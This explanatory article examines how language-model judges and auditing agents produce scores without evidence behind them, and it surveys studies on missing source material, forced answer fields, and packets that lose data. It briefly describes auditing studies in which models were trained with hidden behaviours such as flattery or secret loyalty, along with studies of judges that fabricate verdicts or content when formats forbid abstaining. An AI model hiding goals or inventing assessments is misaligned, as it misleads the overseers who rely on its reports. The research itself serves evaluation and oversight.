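# Invented scores from language models acting as judges and auditors

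## What makes a score a measurement

An LLM judge is a large language model that people use to score, label or compare outputs, usually those of another model. Developers use judges to rank new models, filter training data and check answers before a user reads them. An auditing agent is a language model with tools that investigates a system or its records and writes up what it found. Both produce exact-looking numbers, such as 87 out of 100 or "15% of transcripts". Some of these numbers come from a count or a test that somebody could repeat, but they look the same as numbers that don't.

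Suppose a customer-service assistant answers a question about a warranty from three company documents, and a second model grades the answer. The grading prompt asks for "factual accuracy" from 0 to 100 and includes the question and the answer, but not the documents. The judge returns 87. It could base that score only on the prompt and whatever its training data contained about warranties, but most readers will assume that it compared the answer with the documents and found it mostly right.

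That 87 is an invented score, meaning a number given in an assessment without a measurement basis. A measurement basis is the count, computation, test or validated judgement that a number rests on and that someone else could check. An invented score can still be correct, as this one would be if a person later went through the warranty answer and found that 87% of its claims held up.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case of this sort. An assistant had to say what people typically pay to build a second floor onto their home. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. Human annotators marked the reply as an error because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply reported nothing wrong in three separate runs, but flagged the reply when the passages were added. Better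 models did not make up for the missing text. Across three judges and 1,100 human-labelled claims, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items left alone, so that 0.5 is chance) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges did slightly better than chance without the source, presumably because the models had learned something about the topics in training.

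### What judges and auditing agents do

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge's input as the item under evaluation combined with a context, usually a prompt template. The judge may return a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Scores commonly range from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. A careful template also includes a rubric, the written criteria and level descriptions that the judge should use to score the item.

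A judge can grade each answer by itself (pointwise scoring) or read two answers and name the better one (pairwise ranking). The order of presentation can sway a pairwise choice, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, run each pair in both orders and average the results. A ranking is a weaker claim than a score, because the better of two answers may still be terrible. A score of 7 places an answer on a scale, so someone must have defined what a 7 means.

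Auditing agents work over many steps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an agent look for them. The agent writes system prompts, converses with the target model and can call extra tools. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must narrow its findings to ten predictions, and another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its best tool. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

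The researchers knew the answers in advance, so they could calculate these success rates by counting correct results. An audit of a deployed system has no planted answers to check against. If the agent reports that a behaviour occurs in 15% of conversations, the reader needs a provenance record, which is a stored link from that number to the data and computation that produced it.

### How the number comes out

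A language model writes one token at a time. Where the score belongs, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, digits included, and software turns those probabilities into a score. Suppose the model assigns 0.15 to "3", 0.45 to "4" and 0.40 to "5" on a scale from 1 to 5. Taking the most likely digit gives 4. A random draw gives 5 about 40% of the time. The mean, $\sum_k k\,p(k)$, is 4.25.

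Wang and colleagues found that using the mean score instead of the most likely digit identified the better of two answers more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many contradictions between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices to the information lost by reducing a score to a single digit. For yes/no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of the "yes" tokens by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens, and treats the printed verdict as that figure reduced to one bit.

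None of this arithmetic requires evidence. The model assigns probabilities to digits because the prompt calls for a digit next, and some digits are more likely whatever the item is, a bias that *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to remove. A narrow spread of probabilities doesn't show that a score is a measurement either. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before scoring answers in RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known preferences, the standard deviation of its scores (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) fell from 0.103 to 0.039, but its accuracy, using the mean, went from 88.0% to 87.4%.

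The output format can then force a judge to give a number. Gu and colleagues explain that in constrained decoding, software blocks every token that the format does not allow at that point. If the format requires an integer for factual accuracy, the judge will produce one. A required slot that accepts no answer meaning "not known" is a forced field. It rules out abstention, which is a judge's explicit statement that it cannot give a score on the evidence it has. Missing scores are rare in practice. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), each judge that graded an AI dental hygiene coach was supposed to return 8,400 scores. One judge had 54 missing, or 0.6%, which the evaluators attributed to parsing trouble rather than skipped items.

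Software can even turn a sensible score into a wrong one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that writes scores from 0 to 100 digit by digit. Code written for single-token scores reads an 85 as an 8. Every answer then falls below the study's minimum for coherence, with no error message. The researchers caught this only because they looked at the judge's raw tokens before scoring anything.

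### Four kinds of number

Some scores are counted or computed. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) scores each answer against a list of points that a correct answer should contain. The judge decides whether the answer covers each point, and the score is the share covered, so three points out of four make 0.75. A fixed rule outside the judge gives 0 to any answer that is empty or cites nothing, which determined the score for 8 of 400 records. The procedure still relies on judgement, but another reader can dispute the decision on each point separately. A score measured this way can still be wrong. The judge receives only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so a point made later would count as missing. Readers could find that mistake because the released records contain the exact text that the judge received.

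A calibrated judgement is an overall verdict or mark whose relation to the truth someone has measured on a calibration set, a collection of items with trusted labels. The claim-checking experiment of Kumar and colleagues provides the data for one. Their judge wrongly flagged 15% of the claims that human labellers had called supported when it could see the source document, and 43% when it could not. A user therefore knows how often to expect a false alarm on similar claims. Anyone with the labels can check that rate, even though nobody can recompute an individual verdict.

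An uncalibrated judgement is based on evidence, but it remains an informed impression until someone compares such scores with trusted labels. *FindLink* (2026) prompts its judge for one holistic score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The judge must weigh correctness, support from the supplied evidence, citation quality and several other criteria equally, and an unsupported core claim normally keeps the score at 2 or below. The rubric is thoughtful, but no reader could work out from its criteria why an answer got 3.5 rather than 3.

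The warranty score is invented partly because of its name. In *VisProve* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific documents, the judge also works without the documents. It receives the question, a reference answer and the system's answer, and gives a score from 0 to 5. But the study reports this score as an auxiliary signal of answer quality, keeps it out of the overall score and does not claim that it measures whether the answer came from the right evidence. The score covers only the comparison the judge could make, between the system's answer and the reference answer.

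As a working test, a number has a basis if it would change when the relevant evidence changed and if another person could check it. Both conditions are necessary. A judge set to be deterministic may return 87 on every rerun, which lets another person confirm the score but not anything about the warranty. The change also has to come from the evidence. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the range of numbers the judge could use lowered a benchmark's average from 97.4 to 89.9 on a common 0–100 scale. The simplest way to check the first condition is an evidence-removal test, which the warranty pipeline ran by accident: score the same item without the needed evidence and see whether the judge still gives a number.

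### Construct, reliability and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies to LLM judges the vocabulary that psychologists and political scientists have long used when turning vague qualities into scores. The construct is the quality a score should capture, such as factual accuracy or harmfulness. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same thing is scored repeatedly, and random error lowers it. Validity is how far a score reflects the construct and not something else, and it is lowered by systematic error.

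A pipeline can skip the steps that connect a quality to a score. In the scheme that Chehbouni and colleagues adopt, a researcher starts with a broad concept ("being accurate"), defines it precisely ("the share of the answer's claims that the supplied documents support"), designs a procedure to apply the definition, and only then obtains scores. The warranty template skipped the definition and the procedure.

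Their paper questions four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges. One is that the judges can stand in for human raters. The usual evidence is a correlation with human ratings, but researchers have collected those ratings inconsistently. For SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, human annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Later studies validated LLM judges against those ratings but had the judges use scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, with different definitions of fluency or none.

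The assumption that models are capable evaluators conflicts with findings that they replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Their written explanations sound plausible, but the studies that praise these explanations did not test whether they reflect how the model produced the score. Chehbouni and colleagues question the assumption that judging scales well, because models from one family often generate the training data, judge the results and favour models from their own family. They also cite work in which small changes to the text made safety judges classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. The last assumption, low cost, has the least to do with measurement. They object that it leaves out the work lost by poorly paid annotators and the energy the models use.

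This position paper relies on other people's experiments, and its strongest argument is about the weakness of the human standard. Its categories of reliability and validity can miss invented scores, because they describe patterns in the scores, and invented scores can show acceptable patterns. If the warranty assistant's answers are on average 87% accurate, a judge that returns 87 for every answer is perfectly consistent and has the right average, even though it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

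### Biased scores and misnamed scores

A judge can have all the evidence and still read it with a bias. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to catch answers that cite an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors from these alone. Shah and colleagues then added one line from an incomplete amendment record, which listed the old document as still in force. Gemini's catches fell to 1 of 24, GPT-5.5's from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9 and those of the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. They claim this only for four judges and one collection of documents, but it is still bias, and it needs a different repair from invention. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of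 the catches it had lost, whereas no warning could have helped the judge of the warranty answer.

Another fault is to measure one thing carefully and report it as something else. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the study. Three agents, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor, wrote travel plans together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge received six true facts and one agent's output, and listed every fact that the output contradicted. The score was the fraction of the six facts it listed. When all agents received each other's outputs, the average score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which Rodrigues had interpreted as a false belief spreading through the team.

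However, teammates quote each other. An agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong city while disputing it, and the judge counted the sentence as a hallucination. For the re-score, three judges from three companies labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. Sharing outputs raised the rate of wrong mentions, which is the sum of the wrongly asserted and attributed rates, by 0.1996. The attributed rate rose by 0.2204, while the wrongly asserted rate changed by −0.0208 (95% interval −0.0458 to +0.0041). In 49 of the 50 outputs by teammates who had received the wrong destination, the teammate reported it as someone else's claim, and in the other the teammate gave the right city.

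Rodrigues also calculates the most that reporting alone could add to the score. The destination and its airport are two of the six facts, and teammates wrote five of every eight judged outputs, so the maximum is 2/6 × 5/8, or 0.208. The teammates' reports of those two facts added 0.204.

The correction also has weaknesses. The three judges agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.763, where 1 is perfect agreement), but as Rodrigues notes, this shows reliability, not validity, and no human has yet checked the labels. The main comparison has only ten trials with shared outputs, all from one experimental set-up. In 40 new trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.0505 if two Claude judges had to agree and rose by 0.0161 if either one sufficed. A little spreading is therefore still possible, but not an effect anywhere near the original 0.265.

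The original score passes the working test because it changed with the text and the saved outputs could be scored again. It measured how often wrong values came up, but it was published as a measure of hallucination. For an older set of runs with a similar reported rise, only the judge's summaries were saved, so nobody can now find out what those numbers measured.

### Human graders

Human examiners also give an essay 7 out of 10 without counting anything, and few people would call the mark invented. Yet their marks for the same answer can differ widely. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1.0, 7.0 and 8.0, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. The LLM judges and at least two of the examiners noticed that the answer never names the provision that decides the case. The examiner who gave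 1.0 objected that the reasoning left it out, and the one who gave 7.0 found it implicit. One answer proves little about examiners in general. But the models' agreement is not a good reason to prefer them, since they may share an error, and no single examiner's mark should be taken as the truth.

Holistic marks from either source can be informative. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, and in about 83% of cases the answer with the higher mean score was the one that human raters had unanimously preferred. That result supports using the scores to choose between two answers of the kind tested. It does not establish what a 7 means by itself, or whether an answer that scores 7 is good enough to release.

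The objection is right that a mark doesn't need a count behind it. But whoever gives the mark, it needs to be validated for its intended use, and the mistake is presenting an unvalidated mark as a measurement. An examiner who hasn't seen the sources can write "reads well, sources not checked" in the margin. The warranty template had no room for such a note, only for a number under the words "factual accuracy".

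## Checking that the evidence reaches the judge

The warranty judge never received the company's documents because its template had no place for them. A judge can also be left with nothing to read when its template is complete, if the software that fills the template loses text. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case of this in a pipeline that grades the individual steps of AI agents.

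An agent's recorded run, or trajectory, is a structured file of messages, tool calls and tool results. A program called a renderer turns the file into a plain-text packet, and the judge reads only the packet. Agents often leave the message text empty and put the action, such as a flight search with its dates, in a separate field for tool calls. The renderer copied messages and tool results but not that field, so 53 of the 60 steps under assessment came out blank, and the other seven kept some text but lost their tool calls.

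The usual safeguards did not catch the missing calls. Every packet matched its stored hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed, and these packets had lacked the calls from the start. Two checking programs written for the study also passed all the packets.

### What five judges did with blank steps

The study used 30 trajectories from function-calling exercises and simulated customer service, with each step already labelled correct, neutral or wrong. From each trajectory, the researchers chose a tool-calling step that began a run of wrong steps and the nearest earlier tool-calling step labelled correct. For each chosen step, the judge read a packet containing everything up to that step and answered "yes", "no" or "cannot decide" to whether the step was an error. Each judge read every packet twice,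 and a step counted as flagged only if both answers were "yes".

| Judge | Blank wrong steps flagged (of 26) | Blank correct steps flagged (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 19 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" both times on all 26 blank wrong steps, and at least once on each of the 27 blank correct ones. The other four judges together flagged 63% of the blank wrong steps and 55% of the blank correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra distinguished the two groups somewhat, perhaps because the packet still included the earlier conversation, but GPT-5.6 Luna flagged a larger share of the correct steps than of the wrong ones. Although many of these flags match the labels, they are the yes-or-no version of an invented score, because the judges called an action an error when it was missing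 from the text.

The table is not a ranking of the models, because Opus 5 read its packets from files while the others received them in the prompt, and the prompts, settings and dates also differed.

### How the missing calls produced a finding

The pipeline's purpose was to measure how seeing later events changes a judge's verdicts. It compares short packets, which stop at the step, with full packets, which run to the end of the trajectory. Let $P$ and $F$ be the numbers of flagged steps in short and full packets, with $E$ for wrong steps and $C$ for correct ones. The main contrast is

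$$G = (F_E - P_E) - (F_C - P_C)$$

A high $G$ would mean that hindsight helps the judge catch errors and doesn't just make it flag more of everything. With the original packets, Opus 5 flagged 2 wrong steps in short packets and 17 in full ones. It flagged 0 and 2 correct steps, so $G = (17 - 2) - (2 - 0) = 13$. With the calls restored, it flagged 20 wrong steps in short packets and 22 in full ones, and 2 correct steps in each, so $G = 2$. The 95% interval for this second $G$ includes zero.

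Most of the apparent benefit of hindsight came from counting "cannot decide" as no error. Of the 17 flags on wrong steps in full packets, 14 were on steps that were blank in the short version, where Opus 5 had abstained. The other four judges had contrasts of 0, 5, 4 and −1 on the same defective packets. Opus 5, the most cautious judge, therefore gave the most misleading result. Neither its abstentions nor the other judges' flags showed that calls were missing. The answer format let a judge abstain, but the pipeline had no category for a defective packet.

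### Four obligations and their tests

Xia and colleagues derive four obligations for the software between the record and the judge. Each has a test that runs without a live judge. When a test must establish what a judge would have read, a small stand-in program, called a stub, opens the packet and records a hash of its contents.

Rendering must preserve required content. To test this, a developer renders a message with no text and an action in the tool-call field, then compares the rendered action's name, arguments and position with the source record. The developer also checks that the packet omits what the judge must not see, such as the benchmark's label. The study's repaired packets are still incomplete because their tool results don't include the name of the tool that produced them.

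Every checker must cover the requirements assigned to it, which can be tested by breaking each requirement on purpose. Xia and colleagues constructed 38 violations, of which 34 reached both checking programs. Both programs accepted one of those 34, a tool result with no matching call. The plan required calls and results to match one to one, but each program checked only that every call had a result, not that every result had a call. Because both programs followed the same plan, they could share an oversight even though their code was separate. One program also contained a hash comparison that could never fail, because it computed the expected hash from the text it was checking.

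A failed check must stop every later stage. In one test, the program that builds packets wrote one without its tool call and exited with an error, and the researchers let the later stages run anyway. Those stages copied the packet, confirmed its hash and delivered it to the stub. The hash was bound to match because the failed build had computed it from the same defective text. A developer can test for this by making a check fail while packets from that run or an earlier one are still on disk, starting the next stage as usual, and confirming that nothing reaches the judge.

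Finally, the judge must read the same bytes that the last check covered. When the researchers changed a packet after the copying stage had verified it, the stub read the changed version. The test changes a packet right after copying in one run and after the final check in another, and the pipeline should reject the packet both times.

The researchers then added three controls and tried them on 19 constructed faults. The first stopped the run whenever a step or check failed, which dealt with 11 faults. The second checked the files again just before use and dealt with four more. The third matched every tool result to a call and dealt with another three. The remaining fault was a leftover script that did not run under any condition. Two runs without faults completed normally.

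The result is good, but the test favored the controls. The researchers knew the code when they wrote the faults, and they developed the controls on the same 30 trajectories, which come from only 22 user requests. From reading the code, they expect the controls to miss a change made to a packet's line endings before the copying stage. The study covers only one pipeline, chosen because its renderer had already proved faulty, so it can't be used to estimate how common such losses are.

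### What belongs in the packet

A rendering test needs a list of required content, and Kumar and colleagues measured what belongs on it. As in their claim-checking experiment, each judge read the same items with and without the material the answer had to be consistent with, such as retrieved passages or a source article. The prompt and settings stayed the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from that material.

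The source also helped judges find errors that people had marked in the answers of retrieval assistants. Without the retrieved passages, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.217, where F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a tenth of the price or less, scored 0.336 with the passages. Adding a search for contradictions within the answer didn't help the judge that lacked the source. The share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because the faulty answers contradicted the passages rather than themselves.

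The size of the improvement depends on how complaints are matched to marked errors. When a small model did the matching, giving the judge the passages raised the number of errors found from 366 to 514 out of 562. Under a strict rule based on quoted text, the judge did slightly better without the passages (95% against 92%), because it quoted so much of each answer that it was bound to include the errors. The F1 scores and the claim-checking figures are safer evidence because they don't depend on this matching.

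Let $w$ be the situation in which an assistant wrote an answer $y$, and let $h(w)$ be the information the packet contains about it. The packet is adequate only if, whenever $h(w) = h(w')$, the answer is acceptable in both situations or in neither. The reply about the second floor is right if the passages don't mention cost and wrong if one gives a price range, but a packet that omits the passages is identical in both situations. A stronger model can only guess better which situation is more likely.

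In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows how such guessing can look like detection. He inserted faults into runs of a simulated refund desk. Four types of fault, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often. When the same model was given all the steps and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs.

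The instruction also mattered. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. Seeing the steps did not make it check the reply against them, and it missed 41 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, including one about cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

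### Where the evidence of an error lies

If judges miss errors because of what the packet leaves out, adding the source should help most with errors that can't be seen in the answer alone. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues rated 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the answer. Adding the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when all the evidence lay outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence lay in the answer. The rank correlation between the rating and the gain from adding the source was 0.646.

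Two sets of translations from English account for part of this. Showing the judge the English original lowered results on those sets by 7 to 11 points, possibly because it shifted the judge's attention from the quality of the translated text to its meaning. Without these two sets, the correlation is 0.578, just under the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Many pipelines already store a correct reference answer, so it is tempting to use that in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries in which human annotators had labelled each sentence as factual or not.

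| Material given with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |

Giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. A faithful summary can include things that the reference leaves out, so the judge flagged sentences that the article supports. The article helped here only by reducing false alarms, and with it the judge found slightly fewer of the real errors.

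On short questions with one right answer, the result was reversed, and the reference answer helped the judge more than the supporting knowledge did. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct reply repeats it. Still, a reference answer is useful when it is the only acceptable answer, but it is misleading evidence when many others would also be acceptable.

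Giving the judge the wrong source is worse than giving it none. Passages from a different item raised its false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, whereas the right passages cut them to 7.5. The amount of source text mattered less. With only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text, though with slightly more false alarms. On long documents, the source hardly helped (0.689 to 0.700), so a judge may receive the source and still be unable to use it.

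A judge without the right material does more damage when a system acts on its complaints. In another experiment, a model revised its responses after reading the judge's report, and a program measured the share of the user's requirements on format, length and wording that the revisions met. When the judge saw only the response, the share fell from 84% to 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 missed requirements but broke 331 that had been met. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the share to 87%. Most deployed judges see at least the user's request, but the share still fell by 8 points when the researchers hid only the requirements from the judge. On question answering, the loss was 3.7 points, only slightly more than the 3.0 points lost when the model revised without a report.

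Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 specific predictions beforehand and tested 81, of which 32 met their thresholds. The broad contrasts held up, but most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed. The reference-answer result comes from one collection of summaries and one judge model, though repeat runs gave consistent results.

### When more evidence changes little

Extra evidence does not always improve a judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied customer-service agents that could change bookings and orders. In 11 episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that violated company policy. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of these, and giving it the policy document or the untruncated transcript did not help. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule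 that compared the database changes with the benchmark's answer key caught all 11 without a model.

Some inputs also duplicate each other. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests judges of web-browsing agents, precision on task success was 62.1% when the judge had both screenshots and a text outline of the page, and 60.7% when it had neither. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that adding the phone's interface data and the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised a GPT judge's score from 87.3 to 90.1, but a Qwen judge's only from 84.0 to 84.3. A builder can therefore leave out some material if a comparison on labelled cases shows that the judge doesn't need it.

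*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge should be able to look up missing evidence, since a fixed packet of evidence can force it to rely on its prior beliefs. But the lookup can also fail. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Reviews That Read Nothing*, describes a model that reviews release notes before a software update. A script guessed each project's repository from its package name, and for 34 of 100 packages the guessed repository did not exist. When this happened, the review noted at the end that the release notes could not be retrieved, but its top line still gave a verdict, "NEEDS ATTENTION".

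### A checklist for one packet

Suppose a customer asks in November 2026 whether a dishwasher bought online in March 2024 is still under warranty. The assistant looks up the order, retrieves three documents and replies that the warranty runs until March 2027. A judge must score the reply's factual accuracy.

The packet contains the question, the reply, the result of the order lookup, a repair guide and two undated documents titled "Warranty terms", one of which breaks off after a page. It also includes a line from a register of extended warranties that reads "no extension recorded". Before passing the packet to any judge, the builder can run eight checks on it.

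1. List what the verdict depends on. This one needs the purchase date, the terms that applied on that date and the rule that selects those terms. The rule is in the assistant's system message, which the packet lacks. The omission is easy to make, because the transcript-scanning library in Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* leaves system messages out by default.
2. Compare the packet with the original record, field by field. The lookup's result is there but the call is not, so the judge can't tell whether the assistant looked up the right order. The builder restores the call with its order number.
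3. Confirm the identity and version of each document. The intact terms date from 2026 and the broken-off ones from 2024, so both need dates. Confirming that files exist is not enough. In Solozobov (2026), *DEMM-Bench*, checks that looked only for the presence of a trace or a data format overstated the evidence in 75% of 64 constructed cases.
4. Look for cuts. The 2024 terms stop before the section on the length of cover, and a judge may not react to that. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, one judge rated truncated replies slightly more complete than intact ones (0.807 against 0.781). Splitting a long record has a similar effect, because a judge that reads each part separately may never see a claim next to its evidence.
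5. State what each record covers. The extension register lists online sales only. It applies to this dishwasher, but the packet should give its scope. Shah and colleagues found that judges missed outdated citations even when the record line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. Labelling the line as an unverified note restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, at the price of more false alarms.
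6. Decide whether a reference answer belongs. The end date of the warranty has one correct value, so a reference could help there. It would be a poor guide to any advice in the reply about booking a repair, which could take many acceptable forms.
7. Match the instruction to the evidence. "Rate the reply's accuracy" leaves the judge free to ignore the documents. The builder asks it to check each claim in the reply against the terms and the order record.
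8. Send the packet to a stub, compare the bytes it reads with the bytes that passed the last check, and stop if any earlier check failed.

If a check fails and the builder can't repair the packet, the pipeline should record a defective input and produce no score. It should count such cases separately from a judge's abstentions.

In this example, the repair changes the answer. Under the system message, the terms in force on the day of purchase apply, and the complete 2024 terms give two years of cover, which ended in March 2026. The original packet included only one warranty length, the three years in the 2026 terms, so even a judge that read all of it would probably have marked the reply correct.

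## Letting the judge leave a score blank

Checks on a packet will miss some gaps, so a judge also needs a way to abstain. The warranty template had only a forced field for the score. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how such fields affect a model's answers by asking thirteen language models the same unanswerable question and changing only the answer format.

### One question in three formats

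The inputs were social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. The question was how people had reacted, which the counts don't show, so a model could give a concrete answer only by making it up. A program could therefore score the structured answers without anyone deciding what counted as an invention.

In the first format, the model answered in a few sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that software can read. The model could abstain in any field, by choosing "insufficient evidence" where it had to pick from a list and by giving an empty value elsewhere. In the third format, every field required an answer, so the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction.

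Usman defines the coerced fabrication rate as the share of outputs in the third format that state concrete values for the unanswerable fields, and the escape utilization rate as one minus the same share in the second format. The escape utilization rate can slightly overstate how often the escape is used, because it also counts outputs that break the format without making anything up.

| Model | Made-up content in prose | In JSON with an option to abstain | In JSON with forced fields |
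|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 40 trials per model, or 53 for Opus in the two JSON formats. GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It made up a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and never did so when the JSON let it abstain, so it could detect that the replies were missing. When the JSON fields were required, it made up a reaction every time, such as a "mixed" opinion with three themes.

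The nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also reached 100% with forced fields. For most of them the format made little difference, because they made up a reaction in an average of 91% of prose answers. When they could abstain, the average was 94%. Gemma 4 26B made something up in only 60% of those trials, so Usman overstates the result in writing that all nine models ignored the option.

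Models asked for JSON can still reply in prose, so Usman reran five open-weight models with constrained decoding to prevent this. They made up reactions in 98% to 100% of trials without the option to abstain and in 100% with it. In about 200 trials (203 according to the text, 40 per model according to the table), no model abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the reaction, the fields that determine whether an answer counts as invented. The models entered "insufficient evidence" 12 times in a fourth field, for the level of controversy. Usman concludes that they can produce the phrase but don't when it would replace an answer. However, all 12 uses came from two of the five models, so the other three may never produce it.

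### Instructions, model families and subjects

Telling a model not to guess often fails when the output format forces it to fill in a field. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut made-up prose answers from 39% to 4%. With forced fields, the same instruction changed nothing for GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models. It worked for Phi-4 14B, which went from 100% to 0% by returning empty values, and Opus 4.8 resisted the format with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction. Still, a team that relies on such a prompt could lose its protection without any sign in the output when it switches from prose to JSON.

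Small models may not follow an instruction to admit uncertainty, even when they answer in prose. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, told a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters to admit when it was unsure of a name, date or number. On all four test questions, the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

The three Claude models responded differently to forced fields. Haiku 4.5 refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53. Sonnet 4.6, the middle model in the range, made up a reaction in 90% of trials whether or not it had the option to abstain. Usman attributes the differences to training, since neither size nor release date explains them. That is plausible, but comparing three finished models can't show which part of the training was responsible.

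The subject also affected how often models made things up. Usman's second set of inputs consisted of 20 support tickets for untranscribed calls. GPT-5.5 again made nothing up in the first two formats and did so 100% of the time with forced fields. None of the Claude models made anything up in any format. Sonnet had readily described the mood of a crowd it couldn't see, but it refused to describe the customer in all 20 trials. When the ticket included the transcript, all four models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence. Builders therefore need to test a model on the form and subject it will be used for.

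In its answers to the tickets, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's sentiment in 20 of 20 trials and complaints in 3, but it never made up a quote. The quote field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available", whereas the sentiment field accepted only the listed categories.

### From categories to numbers

*PhantomFill* tested categories, themes and quotes, not numeric scores. Judges probably treat a field for a number from 1 to 10 much like the sentiment field, since neither has room for a note, but this is an inference from a different task.

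Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, come closer to a direct test. They had 26 models score answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. The same models then scored the same answers after the researchers had replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or done both. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, their measure for answers with $y > 1$ is the average of

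$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

which is the drop in the score as a share of the largest possible drop. A value of 0 means that the score never fell, and 1 means that it always fell to the minimum. The average over all the judges was 0.29 with a black image, 0.32 without the question and 0.55 without either. At 0.29, an answer that had earned a 9 would typically still get 6.7 from a judge that couldn't see the picture.

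The judges varied widely on this measure. With both the image and the question removed, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.99 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.20. But even a judge that gives the minimum score of 1 has not abstained, because that score means the answer is very bad, which the judge had no way of knowing.

Lee and colleagues then reran three judges with "N/A" as an allowed answer. The table shows the share of items on which each judge used it.

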